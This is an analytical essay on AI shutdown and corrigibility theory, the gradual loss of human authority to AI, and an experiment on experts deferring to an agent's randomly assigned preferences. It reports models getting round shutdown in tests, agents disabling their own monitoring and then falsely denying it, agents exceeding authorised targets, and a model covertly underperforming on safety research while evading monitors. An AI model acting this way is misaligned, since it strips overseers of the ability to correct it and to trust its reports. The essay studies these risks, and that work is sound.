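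In the simulations, a robot that was more uncertain than the evidence warranted produced less value, and the loss was steeper when it had more actions to choose from. Designers therefore can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible. However, *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human is fallible, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

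### How much human error is too much

Error rates much smaller than one in five can have the same effect. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) discusses an example in which Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book Alice an expensive hotel. Rob thinks the booking is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking outright is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5 if Alice never errs. Because asking gains so little, Rob books without asking once the chance of a misleading answer exceeds about 1.2%. If the range were −40 to 60, Rob would be much less sure that the booking was good for Alice and, by the same arithmetic, would ask at any error rate below about 31%.

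Alice might mislead Rob because the connection is bad, because she is being polite, or because she is fooling herself. An assistant that ruled out these possibilities would misunderstand people in general and do its job badly. For any error rate above zero, Neth can construct a case in which Rob is confident enough not to ask. Neth also shows that some reasonable decision rules, such as those that give extra weight to the worst case, can make a system avoid information even when getting it takes no time or resources.

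This weakens the original appeal of the approach. Nobody knows how to write down human preferences correctly, and the system's uncertainty about them was supposed to make that unnecessary because it would always defer. If deference depends on Rob's starting probabilities, somebody has to get those right instead, which is presumably just as hard.

### Should robots be obedient?

The case against obedience is that people give bad orders. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that follows every order with one that uses orders to estimate what the human wants and acts on that estimate. If the human is less than perfectly rational, the second robot can do better on average, but only by sometimes disobeying. In the long run, the gain is largest with the least rational humans, although the robot learns more slowly from them because their orders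 are less informative.

That proof assumes the robot has the right model. Milli and colleagues also simulated robots with wrong models, in a setting where the human cares about ten features of each action. Robots whose models lacked some of those features disobeyed too often and could do worse than a robot that simply obeyed. Robots whose models included irrelevant extra features obeyed more than necessary but still learned what the human wanted.

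In the benefits office, a missing feature could be the date the rent is due. Suppose the system considers only income and savings, and an officer orders an immediate payment to a claimant who faces eviction tomorrow. No weighting of income and savings explains that order, so the system treats it as human error and disobeys, when in fact the officer knows something the system can't represent.

Milli and colleagues propose a partial check on the robot's model of what people want. One of their robots adopts whichever preferences would make the human's orders most probable. If its model is good, it should nearly always follow a first order. The robot therefore obeys for a trial period of ten orders in their simulation and counts how often its own estimate would have agreed. If the agreement rate is well below 100%, its model probably lacks something and it keeps obeying. They conclude that robots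 should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now designers should err on the side of obedience. The simulations support the advice about obedience better than the advice about eventual independence, since nobody can list all the features people care about.

### Fully updated deference

Milli and colleagues' learning robot became less obedient over time, until it followed only the orders it would have chosen anyway. Critics of the approach call this problem "fully updated deference" and consider it a basic flaw. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) attributes the objection to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, which directs it at the research programme of Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley, where the off-switch game originated.

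A system that is uncertain about its goal lets people switch it off because they have information about that goal that it lacks. But it can also get that information by watching them. Once it has learned all it can, their objections add no information, so it has no reason to heed them. A system that foresees this may avoid being switched off even before then, so that it can finish learning and pursue the goal itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had noticed a version of this problem. In their game, the human's choice is the robot's only source of information. They warned that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, gather the information it needed and then decide.

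Defenders can answer that a system that has learned people's true preferences ought to act on them, and that switching it off would be a mistake by those people's own standards. This is right if the possibilities the system started with included those true preferences. The 2022 essay describes a hypothetical AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour. It would accept advice about the colour, but no amount of advice would make it reconsider the paperclips. The dispute is therefore mostly about whether designers can get the starting assumptions right, and an off switch is most useful when those assumptions are wrong.

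Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that a system with a correct welfare goal still has a reason to make people's veto less likely to be used if it treats the goal as settled and sees no value in correction. Harming people would defeat the goal, but reducing the use of the veto need not hurt anyone. Few people hold the veto compared with the number whose welfare counts, so even some harm to the overseers would weigh little in the total. The likely result is a veto that exists formally but never stops anything. Clark shows that the incentive exists but doesn't predict that any existing system will act on it, and accepts that real uncertainty about the goal can reverse it.

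### Obedience that doesn't depend on the estimate

One response is to make the system stop on command regardless of what it thinks people want. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives a simple example of why this might be necessary. A programming error gives the system a 10% chance of having a reward function with the wrong sign. In half of those cases it causes a loss of 50, which lowers the average result by 2.5. No run can earn more than 2, so the average is negative. Giving the human a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty system calculates that it should ignore the command. If the programmers hard-code obedience to that command, the human can achieve an average of +0.9. Carey argues that people can verify one small module more easily than a whole theory of human values. But the faulty system will take a route on which the command is unavailable if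 there is one, and then it causes the same loss.

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, tries to close such routes with five scores in strict order of priority. The first score is +1 if the system waits for the human and −1 if it acts or switches itself off. The next three reward keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth and avoiding irreversible effects, and the last rewards doing the task. The weights are far enough apart that no gain on the task can make up for a failure to wait. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) likewise ranks the stop instruction above the task, so that no amount of task value can match it.

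In the earlier example, Nayebi's system would wait even at a 1% chance of harm, and accept 7.82 when it expected 9.4 from acting. People would lose the difference whenever the system's confidence was justified. They would also depend more on the overseer. Nayebi proves that a perfectly correctable system can still do harm on average, and the guarantee of net benefit assumes a vigilant human who always switches the system off when her information favours doing so. An officer with four minutes per file may not be that vigilant. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) raises the further worry that whoever controls the corrections can turn a system from broadly useful goals towards private ones.

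The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the problem is as hard as this work implies. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), he argues that a request to stop is itself evidence that something may be badly wrong, especially if people can express how worried they are. Thorstad's dog would rather eat what it finds on a walk, but drops it when told to. The numbers above partly support his argument. A routine "no" from someone who errs one time in five barely changed a confident system's estimate. But suppose people object emphatically to half of harmful actions and to only one in 200 good ones. An emphatic objection then raises the estimated chance of harm from 1% to about 50%, and the system stops. This works only if people keep emphatic objections for serious cases and the system understands how rare those objections are.

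Tests on actual models are inconclusive. Thorstad discusses an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models maths problems and announced partway through that the next request would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got round the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the instructions also told the models to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining how to comply, so unclear instructions seem to account for much of it. The task also involved no serious stakes.

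Thorstad also objects to how much performance some remedies sacrifice. One method trains agents to have no preference about how long they run. In a simple grid game where pressing a button extends play from two steps to five, such an agent chooses between the two lengths at random, even if it could collect far more coins in the longer game. Designers can make that loss as large as they like by adding coins. Whether the loss is acceptable depends on how often systems would otherwise resist shutdown, which the experiments haven't yet established.

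### Predicting what a patient would choose

An unconscious patient can't say what treatment they want, so doctors usually turn to a surrogate, often a relative, who should choose what the patient would have chosen. In *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers*, a 2006 review of 16 studies, David Shalowitz and colleagues found that surrogates predicted patients' treatment preferences correctly only 68% of the time. They did no better when the patient had picked them or had discussed treatment with them beforehand. The studies used hypothetical scenarios, so surrogates' predictions were compared with what patients said they would want, which may differ from what those patients would want when ill.

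The bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler therefore proposed a patient preference predictor in 2014. Researchers would survey many people about the treatment they would want if they lost the capacity to decide, and measure how their answers vary with characteristics such as age and sex. Doctors and relatives could then look up what a patient would most likely choose, given those characteristics. Brian Earp and colleagues suggested a personalised version in 2024, in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*. It would adapt a language model to one person's writing, health records and earlier treatment decisions. They argued that this was technically feasible, but didn't test it on patients.

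One argument for a predictor is that it only has to be more accurate than surrogates, who are right 68% of the time. It might also spare relatives distress. A 2011 review by Wendler and Rid found that at least a third of surrogates suffered emotionally from making these decisions, sometimes for years. A prediction based on the patient's own past choices could also protect the patient from a relative who follows their own wishes instead.

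But average accuracy can hide whom the errors affect. Suppose 70% of patients with some condition would refuse resuscitation. A predictor that always says "refuse" is right 70% of the time, slightly better than the surrogates in the review, but it is wrong about every patient who would want it. The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin objected in 2018 that bare statistics about a group are the wrong kind of evidence for deciding how to treat one of its members, much as a court wouldn't convict a man merely because most people in the crowd with him were guilty. The personalised version partly meets this objection because it draws on what the individual patient wrote and did.

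Even an accurate prediction of what a patient would want is not consent. Consent is something a person does, and it changes what others may do to them. If a system correctly predicts that a patient would agree to surgery, the patient still hasn't agreed. But a guess by the patient's sister isn't consent either, so the lack of consent alone is no reason to prefer her guess to the system's prediction. She has a stronger claim if the patient appointed her, because the patient then did authorise something. By the same reasoning, people could authorise a predictor in advance, say how much weight it should have, and name someone who may override it. Without such an authorisation, the prediction is better treated as advice for the surrogate to weigh. If the patient can still answer, a doctor has no excuse for consulting the predictor instead.

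People seem to distinguish between consulting an AI and letting it act for them. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) built three AI advisers for each of 121 participants, all based on the participant's own values, and asked which they would use for various everyday tasks. Participants rejected all three in 12% of choices about which to consult and in 38% of choices about which to let act on their behalf. The tasks were hypothetical, but participants did not always let an adviser act for them even when it shared both their values and the conclusions they favoured.

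### Wider permission and hidden underperformance

Software agents must constantly judge what they are permitted to do, because a short instruction rarely spells it out in full. In October 2026, ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* on two cases disclosed by OpenAI in which agents had read routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI said that this might be harmless over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation. It is therefore unclear whether the agents had formed anything like Rob's confident estimate of what Alice wants. The effect on the people in charge was similar, because the agents acted on permission that no one had given.

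When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra a month earlier, it reported a test of whether a model exceeds its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. That is a large improvement, but the test doesn't measure whether an agent misreads routine instructions, which it may do even if it respects the limits of hard tasks.

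Systems can also do less than people asked. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, published in November 2026, compared GPT-6 Astra's performance on matched coding tasks described in two ways. The model completed about 10% of the graded items when the work appeared to be safety research and about 16% when it appeared to be research on making models more capable. GPT-5.6 Sol had shown essentially no such gap. The drop coincided with signs of ethical doubt in the model, such as doubt about teaching other models to evade monitoring, and OpenAI's monitors mostly failed to detect the underperformance.

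OpenAI accepts that for many of these tasks the model would arguably have been right to refuse openly. If it does, the researcher knows the work hasn't been done and can explain the purpose, change the task, use another model or do the work herself. If the model instead does the work badly and says nothing, she may conclude that a promising safety method has failed and drop it. She would then believe the decision was hers, when the model's judgment about the project had determined the outcome.

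### What developers' rules say

The leading developers publish rules for such situations. The late 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec ranks OpenAI's own rules above the instructions of the business deploying the model, and the business's instructions above the user's. If a request seems to conflict with the user's broader goals, the model may point this out but should respect the user's final decision. Agents must stay within an agreed scope of autonomy. Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Claude should similarly respect people's right to decide matters within their own purview. If a programmer wants a bug fixed in a way Claude thinks is poor, Claude can voice its concern but should then fix it as asked.

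Both documents put the company's own limits ahead of users' wishes. They differ more in how they justify deference. The Model Spec relies mainly on its ranking of instructions. Anthropic generally prefers cultivating judgment to imposing rules, but it makes an exception for human oversight. Claude may object to being stopped or corrected but must not resist through deception or sabotage, and this is meant to hold however confident Claude is in its own reasoning. This approach is close to the reply by Carey and Nayebi, but it is written as guidance for a trained model instead of as a mathematical guarantee.

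Anthropic's and OpenAI's guidelines on declining a task are similar. Anthropic lets Claude decline as a conscientious objector without giving its reasons, but Claude must make clear that it is declining and must not present a deliberately weakened result as its best effort. In the Model Spec, OpenAI asks the model to be forthright about its actions, especially those that would surprise the user. Hidden underperformance of the kind OpenAI found would violate both sets of guidelines.

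Publishing rules for a model doesn't guarantee that it will follow them. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested models against their own developers' rules, with a model from the same developer as judge. Anthropic's scored 0.816 out of 1, OpenAI's 0.759 and Google's 0.64. The models and rules tested were older than the current ones, and some failures were caused by the rules' wording. OpenAI's rule on imminent harm told models to avoid overstepping and to give only generic advice, so the judges marked models down for explaining how to perform CPR. This kind of audit also grades one answer at a time, so it could easily miss a gap like GPT-6 Astra's, which OpenAI measured by giving the model matched tasks under two descriptions.

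## Theories of how human authority is lost gradually

People can lose effective authority over an AI system even if it never disobeys them. A reviewer may stop using her power to reject its proposals because checking them takes time and they are usually right. Economists modelled this kind of loss in the 1990s, with a boss and a subordinate in place of the reviewer and the AI.

### An uninformed boss

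Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In its model, a principal with formal authority and her agent must choose one of several projects or do nothing. At first neither knows what the projects are worth, and some are so bad that doing nothing is better than choosing blindly. Both can make an effort to find out more.

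- E is the probability that the principal learns what the projects are worth, and e is the probability that the agent does.
- B is what the principal gains from the project that suits her best.
- α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of B she gets from the project that suits the agent best. It measures how closely their interests agree.

An informed principal picks her own favourite. If only the agent is informed, it proposes its favourite and she approves, because αB is better than the nothing she would get by refusing. If neither is informed, nothing happens. After subtracting the cost of her effort, g(E), the principal expects

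EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E)

The agent's proposal therefore settles the outcome with probability (1 − E)e, although the principal could always have rejected it. Her best level of effort, E, satisfies g′(E) = (1 − αe)B. She investigates less when the agent is better informed or shares more of her interests, because she then gains less from finding out for herself.

The principal could be a reviewer and the agent an AI system. If B is 1 and her effort reduces her payoff by E²/2, she chooses E = 1 − αe, where E and e are the probabilities that she and the system are informed. When α is 0.9 and the system is informed half the time, she is informed 55% of the time and the system decides 22.5% of cases. If the system improves until it is informed 95% of the time, she is informed only 14.5% of the time and it decides 81% of cases, although her formal authority hasn't changed. The model also assumes that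 she knows α. If she believes it is 0.9 when it is really 0.5, then with the improved system she will be informed in 14.5% of cases instead of the optimal 52.5%.

Aghion and Tirole's model fits AI badly in one respect. In the model, an agent works harder when the principal is less likely to overrule it, which gives a firm a reason to hand over formal authority as well. Software doesn't work harder when people overrule it less often. The model is therefore better at explaining why effective authority might pass to an AI system than why an office should give up the right to decide.

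### When checking stops being worthwhile

Suppose a missed error creates 50 minutes of later work for the office and a check takes 2 minutes. If checks caught every error, the reviewer should check whenever the error rate is above 4% (2 divided by 50). A check would save an average of 5 minutes of later work at a 10% error rate, but only half a minute at 1%, which is less than the time it takes.

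If checks catch only 80% of errors, the savings fall to 4 minutes and 0.4 minutes. Her two choices stay the same, but the break-even error rate rises from 4% to 5%.

| System's error rate | Does she check? | Errors that get through | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Yes | 2% | 3 minutes |
| 4% | No | 4% | 2 minutes |
| 1% | No | 1% | 0.5 minutes |

When the error rate drops from 10% to 1%, the errors that get through fall from 2% to 1%, and human control over individual cases disappears. An office that tracked only accuracy would correctly report an improvement. Because accuracy can improve while human authority is lost, evidence about one can't establish what has happened to the other.

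Claimants are worse off in the 4% row. The system makes fewer errors than at 10%, but twice as many get through because nobody is checking. The office still saves a minute per case. The 50 minutes it counts for each missed error include only its own extra work, not what a wrongly refused claimant goes through. If it counted 500 minutes instead, checking would be worthwhile at any error rate above 0.5%.

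### Six steps in an office

So far we have assumed that the reviewer's time, skill and workload stay fixed. In a real office, they may change in ways that make checking less likely. The order of the steps below is a hypothesis, and an office could skip a step or stop at any point.

Humans might begin to lose authority when an AI filters their options, such as which files an officer sees or which three retraining courses she can offer. To test whether the filter affects decisions, the office could put back a random sample of the excluded options without marking them. If officers choose these about as often as the others, they would have decided some cases differently without the filter.

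Next, the office requires a written justification only for overrides. An officer who overrides spends six minutes on the form that day, while an error the officer misses is handled months later by a different team. An office could introduce the form in randomly chosen teams and compare their overrides with those of other teams. A fall in total overrides wouldn't be enough to show harm, since the form may discourage careless ones. The harm would be a fall in overrides that a full investigation shows to be correct.

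Caseloads then rise to match the AI's speed. The officer has four minutes per file, enough for a two-minute check. If managers notice that most approvals take seconds and raise the target to forty files an hour, she has 90 seconds per file, too little to complete a check even when she has doubts. Aghion and Tirole included a superior's overload among the conditions that increase a subordinate's real authority. Evidence for this step would be targets that rise after the system arrives, and override rates for similar files that fall in the busiest weeks.

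Skills fade without practice, and researchers have begun to measure this effect in clinics. In a World Economic Forum article, Bader asks who will have experience in five years if junior employees no longer do the work that develops judgment. In the checking example, if an officer who is out of practice catches 40% of errors instead of 80%, the break-even error rate doubles to 10%. If the system's error rate later rises from 1% to 10%, the officer's checks only just break even, whereas they would have been clearly worthwhile had the officer stayed in practice.

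Officers can also lose their own standards for judging claims. An officer who has seen only scored files may come to think that a suspicious claim is one with a high score. Each year, the office could give officers some unscored files for which investigators have established the correct answer. A drop in accuracy from year to year would indicate that officers had lost skill. If their answers matched the system's more often without becoming more accurate, they would probably have adopted its standards.

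Firms that delegate can then put pressure on their competitors to do the same. An insurer that spends two minutes checking each of 10,000 claims needs 333 hours of staff time, which a rival can save by not checking. Benefits offices don't compete for claimants, but ministers may compare what they spend per claim. Firms cutting review soon after a rival does, even though their own systems haven't improved, would be evidence of this pressure. If the cuts follow gains in accuracy instead, the checking rule explains them without competition.

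Finally, the office stops replacing staff who could refuse. If it goes from fifty officers to ten, it can review only a fifth as many files by hand. Staffing records would show the empty posts. A stronger test would be to switch the system off for a week and see how many claims the remaining staff decide and how well.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes a sequence in which people transfer authority to AI, lose meaningful agency, lose any realistic way of getting it back, and end up permanently disempowered. The paper argues that each transition needs its own evidence or theory, because evidence for one step doesn't establish the next.

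### From offices to whole societies

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues (2025), applies similar reasoning to economies, cultures and states. These systems have served people reasonably well partly because they needed people. Firms needed workers and customers, and governments needed taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI can replace people in these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to human preferences, even if no AI system ever tries to take power. Losing influence over one system can also make it harder for people to regain influence over another. For example, citizens might want the state to correct an economy that no longer serves them, but by then the state may depend on AI companies for its revenue.

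The theory's weakest step is the claim that people lose political influence when their work is no longer needed. Voters who no longer work can still remove a government, so the theory has to explain why elections would stop working as a check. Oil-rich states are a natural comparison because their governments depend less on taxing their citizens, but political scientists disagree about whether oil makes governments less responsive. A useful test would be whether governments become less responsive as wage taxes make up a smaller share of their revenue.

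In *The Threat of Algocracy*, John Danaher (2016) describes how algocracy, or government organised around algorithms, could reduce human authority even if the algorithms work well. He adapts an argument by the philosopher David Estlund about rule by experts. If some public decisions are better than others, and some people are better at recognising them, those people seem to have a claim to decide. The same reasoning gives accurate algorithms a claim to decide. But Danaher thinks legitimate public decisions also require procedures that people can take part in and understand, and that relying on algorithms reduces both participation and understanding.

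Danaher considers resisting such systems and adapting to them, and doubts that either will work without sacrificing other things people value. Resistance gives up whatever improvement the algorithms bring, and a human partner who can't follow an algorithm's reasoning can't explain it to the public. Claimants never had much influence over how officers weighed evidence, so some of the loss is smaller than it sounds, but they could at least ask an officer for her reasons.

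*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. Nobody controls the sunrise, since it happens whatever people do. By the same test, if an officer's claimants would all be paid correctly without her, she gets the outcome she wants but doesn't control it.

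On their account, control requires four things:

- People must be able to set goals and change them later.
- They need a working control loop, which means sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening, over and over.
- They need enough different ways of responding to deal with whatever gets in the way.
- The parts of the organisation must pursue goals that fit together.

A ministry that wants to pay everyone who is entitled could lose control at any point in the loop. If the system can't read some claimants' documents, those people may disappear from the ministry's statistics. If the ministry's managers have no independent standard, they can't decide whether the system's threshold is wrong. And if nobody can issue a payment by hand, managers can't intervene after they find a mistake.

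People can lose control in this sense without any AI gaining it. Chin and colleagues give the example of courts overwhelmed by AI-generated fake evidence. But their definition is so broad that they also count a company disappointed by its AI coding tool. Some loss of control is very common under this definition, and the label gives little indication of how serious it is. They partly address this by asking who has control and at what level. For example, the minister who sets the threshold may gain the control that officers lose.

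### Losing the people who can refuse

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that leaders who want to seize power have usually needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who could refuse. If AI systems take over their work and obey the leader, that check disappears. The leader can then abuse power even if the AI is accurate, understands every order correctly and stops whenever the leader tells it to.

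Suppose an illegal order needs 100 people to carry it out, and each has an independent 5% chance of refusing. The probability that nobody refuses is about 0.6%. If AI does the work of 90 of them, that probability rises to about 60%. This calculation simplifies real refusals, because a leader can replace a reluctant official, and officials often wait to see what their colleagues do. But a leader can replace one objector in a group of ten more easily than several in a group of 100.

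Proposals to make AI obedient, such as Carey's and Nayebi's, mainly concern orders to stop, so they need not conflict with this argument. Designers could build a system that obeys every order to stop but refuses some orders to act. In its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to refuse to help with illegitimate seizures of power, for much the same reason that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar give. It is hard to know whether such refusals would last, since a leader who controlled the model might retrain it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also worry about secret loyalties, which someone could train into a model without its other users knowing.

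The argument is strongest for armies and police forces, where refusal can prevent violence. It is weaker for an office whose staff mostly refuse valid claims out of prejudice. Replacing those staff with AI removes some everyday injustice, but also some protection against a bad minister.

### Objections

An office can reverse delegation by cancelling the contract for its AI system. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that delegation alone doesn't amount to permanent disempowerment, since people may keep effective decision rights, ways to replace the system and institutions able to change the arrangement. How easily an office can go back depends on how far the later steps have gone. One that has used AI only to sort files can do so within a week, but one that has lost forty of its fifty officers, and whose remaining staff catch half as many errors as before, would need to recruit and train people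 while claims piled up.

Societies already rely on experts, often reasonably. Airline passengers don't inspect the engines, and few people think they have lost control of their lives as a result. This reliance leaves power in human hands because engineers are also workers, voters and potential objectors. The argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* is about what happens when institutions no longer need human experts, so it is much weaker if AI advises experts than if it replaces them.

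Another objection is that institutions adopt technology slowly. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. The adoption figures fit their view fairly well. Bader cites OECD data in which the share of firms using AI grew rapidly, from 8.7% to 20.2% in the two years to 2025, but about four in five firms were still not using it.

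Slow adoption gives institutions time to notice and correct problems, but they may not do so. People may be less alarmed by a loss spread over ten years than by the same loss in one year. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan themselves call for institutional reform. Their argument counts heavily against forecasts of sudden, society-wide disempowerment, but only slightly against the six steps happening in an office that already uses AI.

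A more radical objection is that nobody controls a state or an economy to begin with. Chin and colleagues discuss a version in which outsiders can disturb a social system but never command it. They reply that people can still steer such systems imperfectly by changing conditions and incentives, and that this limited ability is worth keeping. An elected government that can raise benefits within a year has some control over poverty, even though it can't command the economy.

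### How experts rate the risk

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 risks in three rounds from September to November 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which experts rate the risks anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own. MIT's summary of the study, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, defines loss of human agency and autonomy as delegating key decisions to AI, or AI making decisions that diminish human control. People may then feel disempowered, become less able to shape a fulfilling life, or lose mental abilities.

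The experts rated five risks as more severe than loss of human agency: dangerous capabilities, competition between developers or states, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information. On average, they estimated the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at above 10% for five risks and at least 5% for all 24, assuming governments and organisations took practical, cost-effective precautions. Loss of human agency was not one of the five risks above 10%, so its estimate lies between 5% and 10%.

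That is still a high figure, but "catastrophe" was defined broadly. It included over a million deaths, losses of at least $100 billion and the global collapse of democracy. One expert pointed out that a year's unemployment for a million software engineers earning $100,000 each would qualify, even if society as a whole was flourishing. The experts were also specialists in AI risk, who may be more worried than other experts, and they had no proven record as forecasters.

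Other features of the survey could have made gradual loss look less severe. It covered only five years, and none of its ten kinds of harm was loss of authority itself, although human rights and democratic norms were close to it. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have found it easier to picture catastrophic security failures than gradual social change. Concentration of power, which ranked fourth, also overlaps with the argument about lost refusals.

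In the written comments, one expert expected the loss of agency to be badly neglected over the next five years, even though people might still be able to prevent the worst outcomes during that time. This expert feared that society would come to depend on millions of interacting AI agents and be unable to "just turn it off". Another gave a 10% chance of catastrophe without further precautions and 5% with them, and held users primarily responsible because they choose what to delegate. A third held developers of general-purpose AI primarily responsible because their design choices determine how much autonomy users keep.

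## Experiments on whether people defer to AI advice

In October 2026, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin at Anthropic published *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, a randomised trial that varied an AI agent's recommendations while keeping the evidence the same. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) explains that people usually assume experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the decisions that matter. The trial tested this assumption on 50 practitioners of causal inference, the part of statistics used to estimate what effect something had.

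### Setting an agent's preferences by coin flip

Each analyst spent about an hour working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on data from a fictional farming cooperative. The cooperative ran an advisory service for its members, and its board was deciding whether to extend or end it. The board would extend the service if it raised productivity by about 3% to 4%, but hadn't said how to measure productivity.

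Before making a recommendation, the analysts had to make four decisions, each with two defensible options. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the options. *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, gives the share of analysts who chose what their agent favoured.

| Decision | One option | The other option | Chose what the agent favoured |
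|---|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| Weight of each farm | All farms count equally | Larger producers count more | 90% |
| Method of comparison | Compare changes over time in farms that joined and farms that didn't | Compare the two groups' levels, adjusted for other differences | 82% |
| Farms covered | Enrolled farms only | The whole membership | 81% |

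A coin flip set which option the agent would favour for each analyst and each decision. The agent had hidden instructions to raise its preference when the analysis reached that decision and to make the best honest case for it. It could not lie, invent data or hide unwelcome results, and it could change its mind if the data clearly refuted its position. A fifth coin flip set its preference on the final recommendation. None of the analysts guessed that the agent's views were assigned.

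Across the four analytical decisions, they chose the agent's option 86% of the time.

### What the coin flip isolates

The 86% can't be the result of the analysts and the agent both finding the correct option, because neither option was correct. The coin also made the agent's preference unrelated to the options' merits.

Suppose 80% of analysts would choose yield per hectare without help. The agent favours that measure for half of the analysts and the alternative for the other half. If all the analysts ignored the agent, 80% of the first half and 20% of the second would still match it, an average of 50%. An option's popularity therefore can't raise the overall match rate above 50%, and anything above that is due to the agent's influence.

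The size of the influence follows from the same arithmetic. Let *a* be the share who choose yield per hectare when the agent favours it, and *b* the share who choose it when the agent favours the alternative. The effect of the agent's preference is *a* − *b*, and the share who match their agent is

(*a* + 1 − *b*) / 2 = (1 + effect) / 2

A match rate of 86% therefore means an effect of 72 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 60 to 83. If nobody chose an option just because the agent opposed it, about 72% of the decisions would have followed the coin flip. The other 28% would have been the same either way, and half of those matched the agent by chance.

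This directly measures what the benefits office could only guess at from its reviewer's 97% agreement rate. The analysts had formal authority over every decision, but in about seven out of ten they would have chosen differently if the agent's preference had been different.

### Persuaded, or going along

The trial doesn't show how much of the effect came from deference. The agent gave reasons as well as a preference, so some analysts may have weighed its argument and found it convincing. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave both possibilities open. A second version of the trial, in which the agent named an option and gave no reasons, would help separate the two explanations.

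In some decisions, the analysts seem simply to have gone along with the agent. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the paper, reports that in 39% of decisions the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. In 77% of decisions, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a side, when many analysts probably had no view yet. Accepting a defensible suggestion is a reasonable way to save time when a question has no right answer.

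Decisions where analysts already had a view are harder to explain. In 38 cases, an analyst stated a preference before the agent did. Analysts switched in 60% of the cases where the agent disagreed, compared with 6% where it agreed. One analyst read the background material for more than 40 minutes and wrote a detailed plan before turning to the agent. The agent wrote the code, then argued for changing two decisions in the plan. The analyst replied, "Okay, let use you recomendation". The sample is small, and experts should sometimes change their minds when they hear a good argument. But every question had a good argument on each side, and the agent gave these analysts only the one selected by a coin flip.

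Human colleagues can have the same effect. In an older experiment described by The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with manipulated asking prices. The agents' valuations followed those prices as closely as the students' did. The students admitted the price had influenced them, but most agents denied it and credited their professional judgment. Herdagdelen and colleagues did not test analysts working with an opinionated human colleague, so nobody knows whether 86% is unusually high.

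### What the analysts said afterwards

After the task, the analysts explained each choice in writing, without being able to look back at their conversations with the agent. They remembered most of their decisions accurately, but 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Just over half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Analysts who had followed the agent every time rated their confidence in their conclusions at an average of 71 out of 100, compared with 73 for those who had departed from it at least once.

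The 15% figure is less worrying than it sounds, because the analysts were asked for their reasons, and people who give reasons don't usually say where they first heard them. A chemist who defends a method needn't name the colleague who suggested it. The analysts may also have come to believe the arguments, in which case they reported their reasons honestly.

Whether they were honest makes little difference to an auditor, because a written justification can't show that someone reached a decision independently if the AI supplied the reasons. The benefits office requires a justification only for overrides, and extending the rule to approvals might only add the system's own arguments to the files. Turner similarly concludes that asking people to disclose how much they relied on AI misses much of its influence.

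### From small choices to the final recommendation

The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. When it favoured extending the service, 54% of analysts recommended extending it, compared with 36% when it favoured ending it. The paper's estimate of the effect is 17 points, with a p-value of 0.069. If the agent's preference had no effect, a gap at least this large would occur about 7% of the time, so the result does not meet the conventional 5% threshold.

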